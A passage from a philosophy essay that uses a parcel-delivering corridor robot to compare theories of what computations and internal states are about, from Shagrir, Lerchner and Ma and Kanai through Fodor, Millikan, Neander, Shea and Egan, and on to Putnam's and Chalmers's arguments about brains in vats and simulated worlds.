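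Shagrir himself thinks that what the voltages represent helps determine which function a system computes. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, he connects a gate to pressure sensors on a robot arm. (His gate goes high when either input does, but the argument also works for the gate in the table.) If a high input means pressure on one side of the gripping surface, the output goes high only when there is pressure on both sides, so AND explains how the arm moves. If a low input means pressure, the output goes low when there is pressure on either side, so OR explains it. The philosopher Mark Sprevak, who presented a simpler two-function gate in 2010, also concludes that representation is needed to settle what a system computes.

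Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he holds that a computational state's identity depends on its function in a mechanism, which we can specify without mentioning meaning. To decide whether a mechanism computes AND or OR, he would look at how it interacts with its context, including which external events cause which internal ones. For a computer, the keyboard and display may be enough context.

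Shagrir replies that the external events can be grouped in different ways too. If an arm can move a lot, a little or not at all, "movement" might include small movements or exclude them. Specifying the movements physically would avoid this, but then a metal arm and a living one could never be parts of the same computation. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, instead use the system's function to determine what it computes. As Shagrir describes their view, this function depends on facts about the environment.

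None of these answers lets an interpreter choose freely what a machine computes. What presses on a sensor and how an arm moves don't depend on how anyone describes them. But on Shagrir's view, what a program's states are about helps to determine what the program computes, so the computation can't by itself explain what the states are about.

### The inscription error

Even if a machine has a computational structure of its own, a theorist can easily mistake some other structure for it. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith describes one such mistake, which he calls the inscription error. A theorist imposes ontological assumptions on a system and then treats them as discoveries about it.

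Suppose a learning program tracks a robot's position by counting wheel turns, and its decisions depend only on which of three equal stretches of a corridor the robot is in. The program's makers think of the corridor as four equal cells, so they write a display that converts the count into a cell number. They then report that the program has learned to distinguish four cells, although the four cells come from the display. They could check this by changing the count just enough to move the displayed robot into the next cell while keeping the count within the same stretch. If the program had the ontology they attribute to it, this should sometimes change what it does, but it never will.

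People can make the same error about a program written by hand. A variable named "room" may lead readers to credit the program with a concept of rooms when it only compares numbers. The program may still draw distinctions of its own, but its variable names are poor evidence of what those distinctions are. Smith's warning is therefore compatible with a machine having an ontology that a careful investigator could discover.

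### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a much stronger conclusion. In March 2026, Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argued that no system could be conscious because of the program it runs. The argument has six steps:

1. A device implements a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract states.
2. The abstract states are concepts. An agent forms a concept such as "red" by extracting what many of its experiences have in common, so concepts exist only in agents that have experiences.
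3. Physics provides stable states, as when a transistor holds at five volts, but not a finite alphabet of symbols. Treating many slightly different physical states as one symbol is a further act, "alphabetization".
4. The same sequence of voltages fits many alphabets. It could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one of these.
5. The mapping therefore has to come from an experiencing agent outside the machine, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker.
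6. So computation presupposes consciousness, and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner compares the mistake he criticizes to what Edmund Husserl called surreptitious substitution. Scientists, he says, project their own alphabet onto a physical system and then claim it was there all along. This is close to Smith's inscription error, except that Lerchner thinks anyone who claims to find symbols in the machine is making the mistake.

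Lerchner's argument depends mostly on its second step. The abstract states in the corridor robot's table aren't concepts in his sense, even if he is right that a cluster of similar data points isn't a concept of red unless somebody has experienced red. They are four distinct items with rules for passing between them, and the table would be the same mathematical object if nobody had experienced a corridor. If computing requires only distinct states and rules, the need for a mapping doesn't show that computing requires experience. Lerchner would have to argue separately that every computation involves concepts as he defines them.

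The third step conflates naming states with grouping them. Lerchner gives the example of a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, which is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has treated the two voltages as the same symbol. But in a working digital circuit, the next transistor also responds to both voltages in nearly the same way, and it would still do so if everyone forgot what the circuit was for. Lerchner would class this as physical stability, not yet as an alphabet. The mapmaker still has to supply the names, but much of the grouping comes from the circuit itself.

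Shagrir's gates show that there may be more than one way to group a mechanism's physical states, so Lerchner is right that a mechanism needn't have a unique computational description. But that doesn't mean it has no computational description until someone supplies one. Chalmers had already allowed that a computer may run several programs at once, each of them objectively.

Lerchner also treats organisms differently from machines. He denies that the brain contains a little reader who interprets its states. In a living thing, he says, metabolic constraints filter a continuous environment into discrete states without any act of choice. He therefore accepts that physical organisation can determine an organism's states, but denies that it can do so in a circuit, because the organism is an experiencing subject and the circuit is not. This difference may matter a great deal for consciousness, but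 it is hard to see why a thing must have experiences to have distinct states.

Lerchner accepts that sensors and motors can solve the referential part of the symbol grounding problem by connecting a robot's symbols to physical data from outside, but he denies that this connection gives the robot any experience. The corridor robot's register could therefore be about the corridor even if Lerchner is right about consciousness.

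Some published responses support Lerchner's argument and others oppose it. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the whole argument and adds three conditions that a mapmaker has to meet. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) also side with Lerchner and trace his main claims back to Searle and others. They argue that Piccinini's approach has the same problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how the description maps onto it, and physical facts alone don't determine these choices.

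### Structure that survives relabelling

The most detailed reply to Lerchner is Ma and Kanai's (2026) *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, which proposes that if consciousness is computational at all, it depends on structure that a system has from its own organisation, not on labels that an observer gives it. Such structure must meet two conditions. It must stay the same when we rename the system's variables, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the axes of a graph. It must also consist of parts that constrain one another, so that changing one part alters how the others develop.

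Ma and Kanai grant that the melody example proves labels depend on an observer, and that investigators have to choose a boundary, a set of variables and a range of interventions before they can study anything. But they deny that these choices are arbitrary in the way labels are. Calling a high voltage 0 instead of 1 can't be wrong about the system because it makes no prediction, whereas a choice of variables may predict effects that don't appear when somebody intervenes.

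Ma and Kanai argue that once investigators have made these choices, the system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail. Under one candidate measure, this is the level at which intervening on the present state gives the most information about the next one. Two investigators who used the same measure on the same variables should arrive at the same level, even if they named the states differently.

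A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), describes a small machine with two one-bit registers, x and y, and a one-bit input. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the input and x's old value was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both registers start at 0 and the input stays at 0, the output is always 0. But if an engineer directly sets y to 1, the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

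A lookup table that stores the correct output for every sequence of inputs would be indistinguishable from this machine from the outside, but it need not have any part that plays the role of y. Somebody could label a group of the table's addresses "y", but changing those addresses wouldn't produce the alternating output. In Kanai and Ma's terms, an observer may find a code under which a system implements a computation, but the system intrinsically realizes it only if the distinctions between the code's states affect how the system itself behaves. By this test, the corridor robot has its own position register, while a robot that looked up each action in a table of past commands and reports might move the same way without one.

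Bishop and Nasuto's objection still applies to the choice of boundary and variables. Ma and Kanai admit that nothing inside the system makes that choice, and that observer-independence holds only once someone has chosen well. But nothing inside a heart makes that choice either. A physiologist may describe the heart as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator, and each description uses different variables, but none of them creates what the heart does. If having to choose variables made a structure the observer's invention, the objection would apply to physiology as much as to computation.

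A more serious difficulty is that the measures may give conflicting results. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria can select different levels of detail in the same system, and they leave the choice between criteria to theories of consciousness. A program could then have several intrinsic structures, and anyone making a claim about its ontology would have to specify which one they meant. This still wouldn't make the ontology depend on the observer.

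The proposal also doesn't specify what the structure represents. Ma and Kanai say they haven't settled whether relations to the environment help determine a computation, and they don't claim that any existing program is conscious. An engineer who set the corridor robot's circuits by hand could find out how the register's states follow one another, but not whether they represent a corridor or a lift.

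## What makes an internal state represent one thing and not another?

A theory of content has to explain what links a state to the thing it is about. It can't rely on somebody who already understands the state, because that would only explain one meaning by another. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the content question and says it has no agreed answer, although psychologists and neuroscientists routinely use representations to explain behaviour.

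To compare the rival answers, suppose the corridor robot delivers parcels. A driving routine compares the register with the value for the destination, issues "move right" while the register is lower and "move left" while it is higher, and drops the parcel when the two match. The left-hand wall is red and the right-hand wall is green, and the sensor reports "left end" when red light strikes it and "right end" when green light does. Now suppose somebody hangs a green coat in the third cell. When the robot reaches the coat on its way to the right-hand cell, its sensor reports "right end", the program sets the register to 11, and the robot drops the parcel one cell short.

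As with the broken sensor, the register was wrong if 11 represents the right-hand cell, but right if it represents the sensor's report or the green light striking the sensor.

### Causes and information

The simplest idea is that a state represents whatever causes it. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins discusses a version that Fodor called the crude causal theory. On this theory, a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. The symbol for cats illustrates two problems with this theory, because some things that aren't cats cause the symbol to occur, and some cats don't.

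The green coat caused 11, so on the crude theory 11 means something like "right-hand cell or green coat", and the register was not in error. Any other cause of 11 would become part of its meaning in the same way, so a symbol could never misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Fred Dretske tried to do better with the notion of information. Goldstein and Levinstein give his definition in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they argue that language models meet several of the conditions philosophers have placed on representation. A state carries the information that p, where p is any claim, exactly when the state makes p certain, with a probability of 1, under suitable background conditions. Applied strictly, the definition has the awkward result that the register carries information about its own inputs but none about the corridor. When the register holds 11, the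 robot is very probably in the right-hand cell, but a wheel may have slipped or someone may have hung up a coat. If the circuits work, it is certain that the past commands and reports were ones that lead the program to 11.

We could add "no slipping and no green coats" to the background conditions, but we would then have to justify that list without mentioning what 11 is supposed to mean. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of p. By that standard, the register carries information about the cell, but also about the light, the sensor's output and much else.

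Dretske distinguished representing from carrying information because a state can represent that p when p is false, but it can't then carry the information that p. In 1981 he proposed that a learning period fixes what a state represents. A teacher makes sure that only dogs cause a pupil's dog symbol, so if a fox causes it afterwards, the pupil has made an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have caused the symbol during training if one had been there, so the pupil could have learned a symbol for dogs or foxes. The teacher didn't intend that, but the theory was meant to explain content without appealing to anyone's intentions. The same objection applies to a robot whose makers calibrated it in a corridor without coats, if a coat would have caused the same internal state.

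### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution ranks the causes. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states it as three conditions. A symbol "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a matter of history.

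The condition about time deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food once did, but their salivation doesn't mean food.

The theory seems to explain why the coat produced a mistake. Coats cause 11 only because they affect the sensor the way the right-hand wall does. If being at the right-hand end stopped producing 11, we might expect coats to stop producing it too, but if every coat were removed, being at the right-hand end would still produce 11.

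But if the makers repainted the wall blue, the wall would no longer make the sensor report "right end", while the coat still would. The link from the wall to 11 therefore depends on the link from green light to 11, but not vice versa. By Fodor's conditions, 11 means green light, and the coat produced no mistake.

Fodor discussed this difficulty himself. It takes a different form when several routes lead to the same state. Here, the program also reaches 11 by counting one move on from 10. Breaking any one route leaves the others working, so there may be no basic law on which all the rest depend. In that case, the theory assigns the state no content. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa add that a well-placed electrode can produce almost any brain state, whatever usually causes it. An engineer can likewise set the register to 11 with no corridor present.

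The value 10 is harder still for causal theories. The sensor reports "neither" in both middle cells, so being in the third cell doesn't cause the register to hold 10. The command "move right" both turns the wheels and changes the register, so the robot's position and the register's value have a common cause, but neither causes the other. A theory on which states represent their causes therefore can't explain how 10 represents the third cell, but an informational theory can, because two effects of one cause can correlate very well.

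Dretske gave the best reply on behalf of information-based theories in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down along the earth's magnetic field, into the oxygen-poor sediment they need. A bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is natural misrepresentation only if the magnets' function is to indicate the sediment. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they worked perfectly. Even if the bacteria could also find the sediment by light, their internal state might just indicate "local magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. No finite list of nearby stimuli would then cover all the cases, and only the distant thing would be common to them.

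This is plausible for a robot that can keep learning to recognise the end of the corridor by an echo, a draught or the feel of a doormat. But our robot can't learn, and neither can an innate sense organ that works in one fixed way. Dretske later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, though he kept the idea that representing something involves having the function of indicating it.

### What the register is for

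On teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Most of these theories take a trait's function to be the effect that explains why selection favoured it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses the example of salivary glands, whose function is to secrete saliva because selection favoured them for doing so. A damaged gland that secretes nothing still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation as a similar failure.

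The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Ruth Millikan's teleological theory. On her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. To find the content, we ask how the representations had to correspond to the world on the past occasions when the consumer's behaviour helped preserve the consumer. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so the splash means danger. Vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. According to David Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, each call is true in the circumstance where the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

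In the robot, the update rules are the producer and the driving routine is the consumer. Suppose a learning process kept this driving routine because its parcels arrived. When the routine dropped a parcel with the register at 11, the delivery succeeded because the robot was in the right-hand cell. Green light helped set the register correctly, but a blue wall and a matching sensor would have worked as well. So 11 means the right-hand cell, and the coat caused an error. This result is much better than the one the causal theories gave, and the account also covers 10, because it doesn't require the content to cause the state.

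If people wrote the program by hand, the register's function comes from their intentions. Intentions are already about things, so appealing to them can't explain where meaning originally comes from. It can still explain how the robot gets its contents from its makers. The function they intended for the register would then matter more than the name they gave it.

### The frog

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. It usually gets a fly, but an experimenter can make it snap at a pellet. Does its visual state mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing"? The state helped feed ancestral frogs by responding to small, dark, moving things that were often flies. All three properties contributed to selection, so appealing to the state's function doesn't obviously determine which of these the state represents.

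On Millikan's theory, the state means frog food, because the prey-catching system needed food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. On her theory, which covers only sensory and perceptual states, such a state represents what that system was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for responding to it. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. A further clause excludes the light and the retinal image, because the system responds to them as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

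Millikan therefore holds that the frog is mistaken about the pellet, while Neander holds that it has correctly seen something small and dark. Neander can still count other responses as errors, such as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch experimenters' hands and even their own limbs. The same disagreement arises over the coat, at least for the sensor's report. Under Neander's theory, the report "right end" means that something green is ahead, which was true, while under Millikan's it means the end of the corridor.

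Paul Pietroski invented a case that is awkward for Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps the kimu avoid snorf. Millikan therefore has to say that the state means there are no snorf here, even though the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf with a red flag in the middle. Carolyn Price defends this result by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red.

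Neander's theory has a difficulty because it requires a causal link between a state and what it represents. Todd Ganson objects that vision estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but have no causal link to it. The register's middle values also correlate with a position that doesn't cause them, so her theory would not extend straightforwardly from the sensor to the register.

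Neander also objected that Millikan's theory yields contents that are far too detailed. Neither an infected fly nor a fly with a crow beside it would have helped the frog, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system receives no signal that carries information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states that match such conditions. The reply is fair, but it brings the producer back into a theory that many readers had taken to depend on the consumer.

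Part of the dispute may come from using one state to explain two things. Someone testing the robot's sensor wants to know whether it responds to green, while someone tracing a lost parcel wants to know whether the robot was at the end of the corridor. Some philosophers accept that a frog's state has no fully determinate content.

### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes content depend on a history of selection or learning, which Donald Davidson's Swampman lacks. In this 1987 thought experiment, particles collide by accident and form an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica talks and jokes as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But on standard teleosemantic theories, none of the replica's states is about anything, so he has no beliefs, true or false.

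Millikan and Neander reject the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H2O, even though nothing but H2O could have been water. Biology also already has kinds that depend on history, since nobody can tell from an animal's body alone whose offspring it is. Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says his theory is about what content consists of in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Other philosophers change the notion of function. Shea bases a thing's functions on its past contributions to its own survival, as well as on selection and learning, so a replica could begin to acquire contents as it kept itself alive.

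The objection is much weaker for a robot that forms by accident in a scrapyard. If it drops a parcel in the third cell with 11 in its register, it is hard to say what it has got wrong, since it never had parcels to deliver. Swampman is more troubling because he may be conscious, and if something seems red to him, one of his states is presumably about red. Nobody has to assume that the robot is conscious. An ordinary copy of a trained program is not a Swampman either, because people copied it for what the original had learned to do.

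Tracking theories, which tie a state's content to whatever the state keeps track of, face a further problem. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that objects might turn out to have no colours, so that our colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time. The theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for this, because whatever a state reliably tracks tends to become its content. If the robot's register were always one cell too high by its makers' reckoning, but the driving routine had learned to allow for that, the parcels would still arrive and it would be odd to call the register wrong. The possibility of a permanent mistake is harder to dismiss for colour.

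### Newman's objection

Structural accounts revive the old idea that a representation resembles what it represents. A register's values may be related to one another as a corridor's cells are, even though the register doesn't look like a corridor. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this second-order resemblance. Cummins later adopted a structural view too, and used it to explain error. He distinguished what a structure fits from the target a system applies it to. The robot's register fits a row of four places, so it misrepresents a corridor of five when applied to it, whatever causes its values.

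Newman (1928) raised a problem for any such account in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. On Newman's definition, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. For example, dots joined by lines can map which people in a group know each other.

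The register has four values, and "move right" leads from 00 to 01, from 01 to 10 and from 10 to 11. Call this relation R. Take any four objects, such as a teapot, the Moon, Napoleon's hat and the number 7. We can pair the four values one-to-one with these objects in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

One of the 24 pairings matches 00 with the teapot, 01 with the Moon, 10 with the number 7 and 11 with Napoleon's hat. We can then define a relation S that holds from one object to another exactly when R holds from the first object's state to the second's. S therefore holds only from the teapot to the Moon, from the Moon to the number 7, and from the number 7 to the hat. Under S, the four objects have the same structure as the register. Each of the other 23 pairings gives a different relation that also produces this structure. From the fact that some relation gives a set of things the register's structure,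 we can therefore infer only that the set has four members.

Newman considered the objection that S is a list and not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does, and argued that real relations with the same structure are easy to find once the objects have names. His example has four objects called a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links the same pairs. We could likewise tie four numbered labels to the teapot and the other objects. The defender then has to say that the corridor's relation is important and the labels' relation trivial, but we can't compare their importance if we know only which things each relation links. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as nearness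 in space and time.

His argument was about knowledge, but it counts equally against the view that content is only shared structure, because that view implies that 11 represents Napoleon's hat as much as it represents the right-hand cell.

### Using the structure

Newman's result depends on leaving the relation among the objects unspecified. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes a reading on which we know only how many objects there are from one on which we also know the structure of their relations, though not which objects they are. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, makes a similar point about content. It is trivial that some relation on the cells matches R, but not that a particular one does. If the relation is "immediately to the left of", only one of the 24 pairings preserves it. If it is "next to", and we also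 ignore the direction of R, two pairings do, the intended one and its mirror image.

Something still has to select the relation, and if the theorist selects it, the content is only the theorist's. Shea answers that the system must be able to exploit the correspondence. It must be able to detect and respond to the relation among its own states, and the matching relation in the world must affect whether its behaviour succeeds. Someone who traces routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shortest exploits the fact that shorter lines on the map match shorter walks in the city.

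A matching structure is not enough to make one thing represent another. Honeybees dance to show other bees where nectar is. In Shea's simplified version, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, so one to five waggles mean 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 metres. If one to five waggles instead meant 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres, and both the dancers and the watching bees followed this scrambled code, they would find just as much nectar. The bees rely on the correlation between each dance and a distance, not on the pattern across the dances.

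We can apply the same test to the robot. Suppose we change the update rules so that 10 goes with the second cell and 01 with the third. If we send the robot from the left end to the third cell, it moves right and the register goes to 10. That is higher than the target, 01, so it moves left, then right again, and repeats this forever. The driving routine fails because it depends on lower values going with cells further left. A robot that instead looked up each value in a list of actions would still work if we rewrote the list to match. Both robots have registers that mirror the corridor, but only the one that compares values uses the mirroring.

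In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory imposes the same condition on trained networks: a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. Mallory also accepts that two vehicles may have the same content, so the mapping needn't be one to one. For example, a robot with two codes for the second cell could still have a map.

Exploitation excludes the teapot and Napoleon's hat, but it can't distinguish the corridor from a lift shaft with four floors, where the same program would work equally well, or from an identical corridor next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories illustrates this with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture resembles both, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. So a structural account must also appeal to causes or history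 to say which particular thing a structure is about.

### Earning the name of representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation at all. He thinks many states that scientists call representations fail this test. Artiga (2026) describes a detector as a mechanism that typically responds to a very specific stimulus and causes a particular effect downstream. Liberal theories count detectors as representations, but Ramsey doesn't. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger.

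If green light tripped a switch that cut the robot's motor, the switch would be like the firing pin. The register is a better candidate for a representation. The sensor can't distinguish the two middle cells, so to explain how a parcel reaches the third cell, we have to mention that the robot keeps a record that stands in for its position. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) defend this kind of distinction in *Structural representations*. They argue that structural similarity is causally relevant to success, meaning that changing how well a structure matches its target would change how well the system does. Swapping two codes in the register changed both the match and the robot's performance.

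The line between detectors and structures may not be sharp. A thermometer detects each temperature, but the heights of its column are also in the same order as the temperatures. In *Madness Rather Than Method*, Miłkowski thinks that his co-author Gładziejewski goes too far in claiming that only structural representations are genuine. This seems right, since the robot that looks up its actions in a list also needs a record of where it is, and it will drop its parcel in the wrong place if the record is wrong.

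Shea's own theory accommodates both kinds. He calls it varitel semantics, partly because it lets various relations fix content. On this theory, a representational system robustly produces some outcome, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Either selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome, or somebody designed the system to produce it. The system produces the outcome using internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, which may be correlations or structural correspondences.

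The parcel robot qualifies, since it can start from any cell and still reach its destination. On Shea's account, what 11 is about depends on which correlation directly explains the deliveries. The register's correlation with the sensor's report helps only because the report correlates with the robot's position, so 11 is about the position. The driving routine also uses the order of the values, so the register carries content through both correlation and order.

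Critics such as Michael Rescorla think Shea's requirements for representation are too weak. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness already produces a minimally robust outcome. Shea could reply that representation explains little in such a simple system. That reply is reasonable, but it makes what counts as representation depend on how much explanation we want, which is close to what deflationary philosophers say.

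### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, one of these deflationary philosophers, wrote in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no informational or teleological account suffices to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that we assume mental representations have. In her alternative, the theory proper specifies a mathematical function that the mechanism computes. Content about the surroundings is an explanatory gloss, which theorists add to show how computing that function helps the system do what they want to explain. For the robot, the theory would be that the register adds one and subtracts one within limits, and the gloss would be that it keeps track of the robot's cell. If the register were in a lift, only the gloss would change. Egan's claim is only about content, and doesn't imply that observers decide what a machine computes.

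Misrepresentation is the hardest thing for this view to explain. If content depends on what we want to explain, it is unclear whether the register was wrong about the coat. Egan can answer that the choice of gloss isn't arbitrary. If we ask why the parcel went astray, the useful gloss is the one about cells, and it is a fact that the robot was in the third cell while its register held 11. If we ask whether the sensor works, a gloss about green light is more useful, and by that gloss nothing went wrong. But she has to deny that there is a further fact about which gloss is true.

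Shea thinks this gives up too much. He holds that content connects internal states with the distant features of the world that a system reacts to and acts on, and that an explanation of successful behaviour would be much poorer without that connection. Egan also finds the connection useful, but they disagree about whether a robot that nobody ever tried to explain would still have states about its corridor. Shea thinks it would, because the robot's history and the correlations that explain its deliveries don't depend on anyone's interest in them. That is a good reason to prefer his account for the parcel robot, whose task and history are clear, but it helps less with the frog.

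The accounts give these answers about the value 11 and the green coat:

| Account | What 11 is about | Was 11 a mistake at the coat? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | The right-hand cell, a green coat or anything else that causes 11 | No |
| Dretske, strict information | The commands and reports that lead the program to 11 | No |
| Dretske, open-ended learning | The right-hand cell, but only in a robot that can keep learning new cues | Yes, in such a robot |
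| Fodor | Green light if that is the only route to 11, and possibly nothing if there are several | No |
| Millikan | The right-hand cell | Yes |
| Neander | Something green ahead (for the sensor's report; the theory doesn't directly cover the register) | No, for the report |
| Shared structure alone | The last member of any set of four things, under a suitable relation | No answer |
| Exploited structure | The last of four places in a row, with causes or history to settle which row | Yes, once the row is settled |
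| Shea | The right-hand cell, because that correlation directly explains the deliveries | Yes |
| Egan | The right-hand cell when we explain deliveries, green light when we test the sensor | Depends on what we are explaining |

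## What do the states of an agent in a simulated world refer to?

The robot discussed so far could be right or wrong about a real corridor. Now suppose a program simulates an agent's body and surroundings, and one of the agent's states tracks a tree. The state might be about a tree, about data in the computer, or about nothing. When Fodor said that Winograd's program had false beliefs about blocks, he assumed its states were about real blocks. Philosophers have mostly worked out the alternatives by imagining a human brain in the agent's position.

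### Putnam's brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines brains that have always lived in a vat. A computer sends their nerve endings the signals a body would send, and adjusts them when the brains try to move. The brains and the machinery came about by chance, so the brains could not have got any of their words from a scientist outside.

As Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, observes, people usually take the vat to be a new version of Descartes's demon. Sceptics use it in an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out in general form. If I know that I have hands, I know that I am not a brain in a vat. I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, so I don't know that I have hands. Putnam replies that I can know I am not one:

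1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if people's use of the word has the right sort of causal connection with things of that kind.
2. An envatted brain's use of "vat" has never had such a connection with vats.
3. So when the brain uses the word "vat", it does not refer to vats.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is a brain in a vat.
5. If the thought is about anything, it is about the vats in the brain's simulated life. The brain's simulated body is not in one of those, so the thought is false.
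6. If I am not envatted, my own thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false for the ordinary reason.
7. So whether or not I am envatted, the thought is false when I think it.

Putnam supports the first premise with the example of an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its track doesn't depict him, however good the likeness. Putnam thinks words and mental images don't refer by resemblance either. The vat keeps the brain alive and so helps to cause all its thoughts, but this doesn't refute the second premise. The vat contributes as much to thoughts about trees as to thoughts about vats, so its contribution can't be what makes "vat" refer to vats.

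The last step shows only that a certain sentence is false whenever I think it. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I must also know that my word "vat" refers to vats, and a sceptic will ask how I know that. Ludwig (1992) reports in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that many critics replied that if Putnam were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean. Ludwig thinks this reply is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes the argument as an apparent refutation of only one version of the vat hypothesis. Even if the argument fails against the sceptic, it may be right about reference. If so, an agent that has always lived in a simulation would have no thoughts about trees outside it, though it might be thinking about something in the computer.

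### An agent that moved yesterday

Putnam's second premise fails for a brain that was taken from its head and put in a vat last night. That brain learned the word "vat" from real vats, so it can correctly think that it is in one.

*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) describes a man who was secretly connected to a simulation yesterday. In the simulation he flies to Las Vegas, gambles, and believes he is in a casino there. The belief is false, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world he grew up in, and his body is in a laboratory in Tucson. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney, are still true. Chalmers contrasts him with someone who came into existence today, with false memories, in an equally new simulation. That person is mostly right about the present and wrong about the past.

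The two people could have the same internal states and receive the same signals all day, yet one would be wrong about being in a casino and the other right. This is like Twin Earth, except that the difference comes from their histories. Someone who lived in the simulated city for fifty years would presumably come to mean that city by "Las Vegas", but it is hard to say when the reference would change.

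### Chalmers on digital objects

Chalmers thinks that an agent who has always lived in a simulation has mostly true beliefs about its surroundings. When it thinks there is a tree in front of it, there is one, and the tree consists of bits.

Chalmers compares two hypotheses. The first is that he has always been connected to a computer simulation of a world. The second, about the nature of reality, is that physical processes consist of computation, that minds lie outside physical space and interact with it, and that beings outside physical space designed the computation as a simulation. The second hypothesis doesn't imply that there are no trees. If physicists found bits underneath electrons, we would conclude that electrons were made of something more basic, as molecules are. Chalmers argues that the two hypotheses describe the same situation, so the first doesn't imply that there are no trees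 either.

Chalmers argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physical processes rather than merely imitate them, no matter how someone implements it or whether they intended it as a simulation. But he adds that the computation must be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences, and that an isolated simulation nobody perceives is only a simulation.

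This argument doesn't depend on a causal theory of reference. Chalmers thinks such a theory is too loose to settle the matter, because a word can have many causal connections and still refer to nothing. His example is "phlogiston", which chemists once used for a substance they thought burning things gave off.

Chalmers thinks that people inside and outside a simulation use some words differently. Someone outside should say that an insider's word "tree" refers to virtual trees, which are not trees. The insider should say that trees consist of bits. Both would be right, because "tree" refers to different things in their languages. But he thinks that other words, such as "friend", "action" and "computer", mean the same inside and outside. So even if Putnam is right that a brain in a vat can't think it is a brain in a vat, it can still think it is connected to a computer simulation.

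The condition about experience makes this argument hard to apply to the corridor robot, which presumably has no experiences. A later paper, *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018), is more useful here. It defends virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects, which are roughly data structures. In his book *Reality+* (2022), quoted in *The Virtual as Personal* (2024), Chalmers says digital objects relate to bits much as physical objects relate to atoms. He means physical data structures, such as patterns of voltages in a particular computer, not abstract types.

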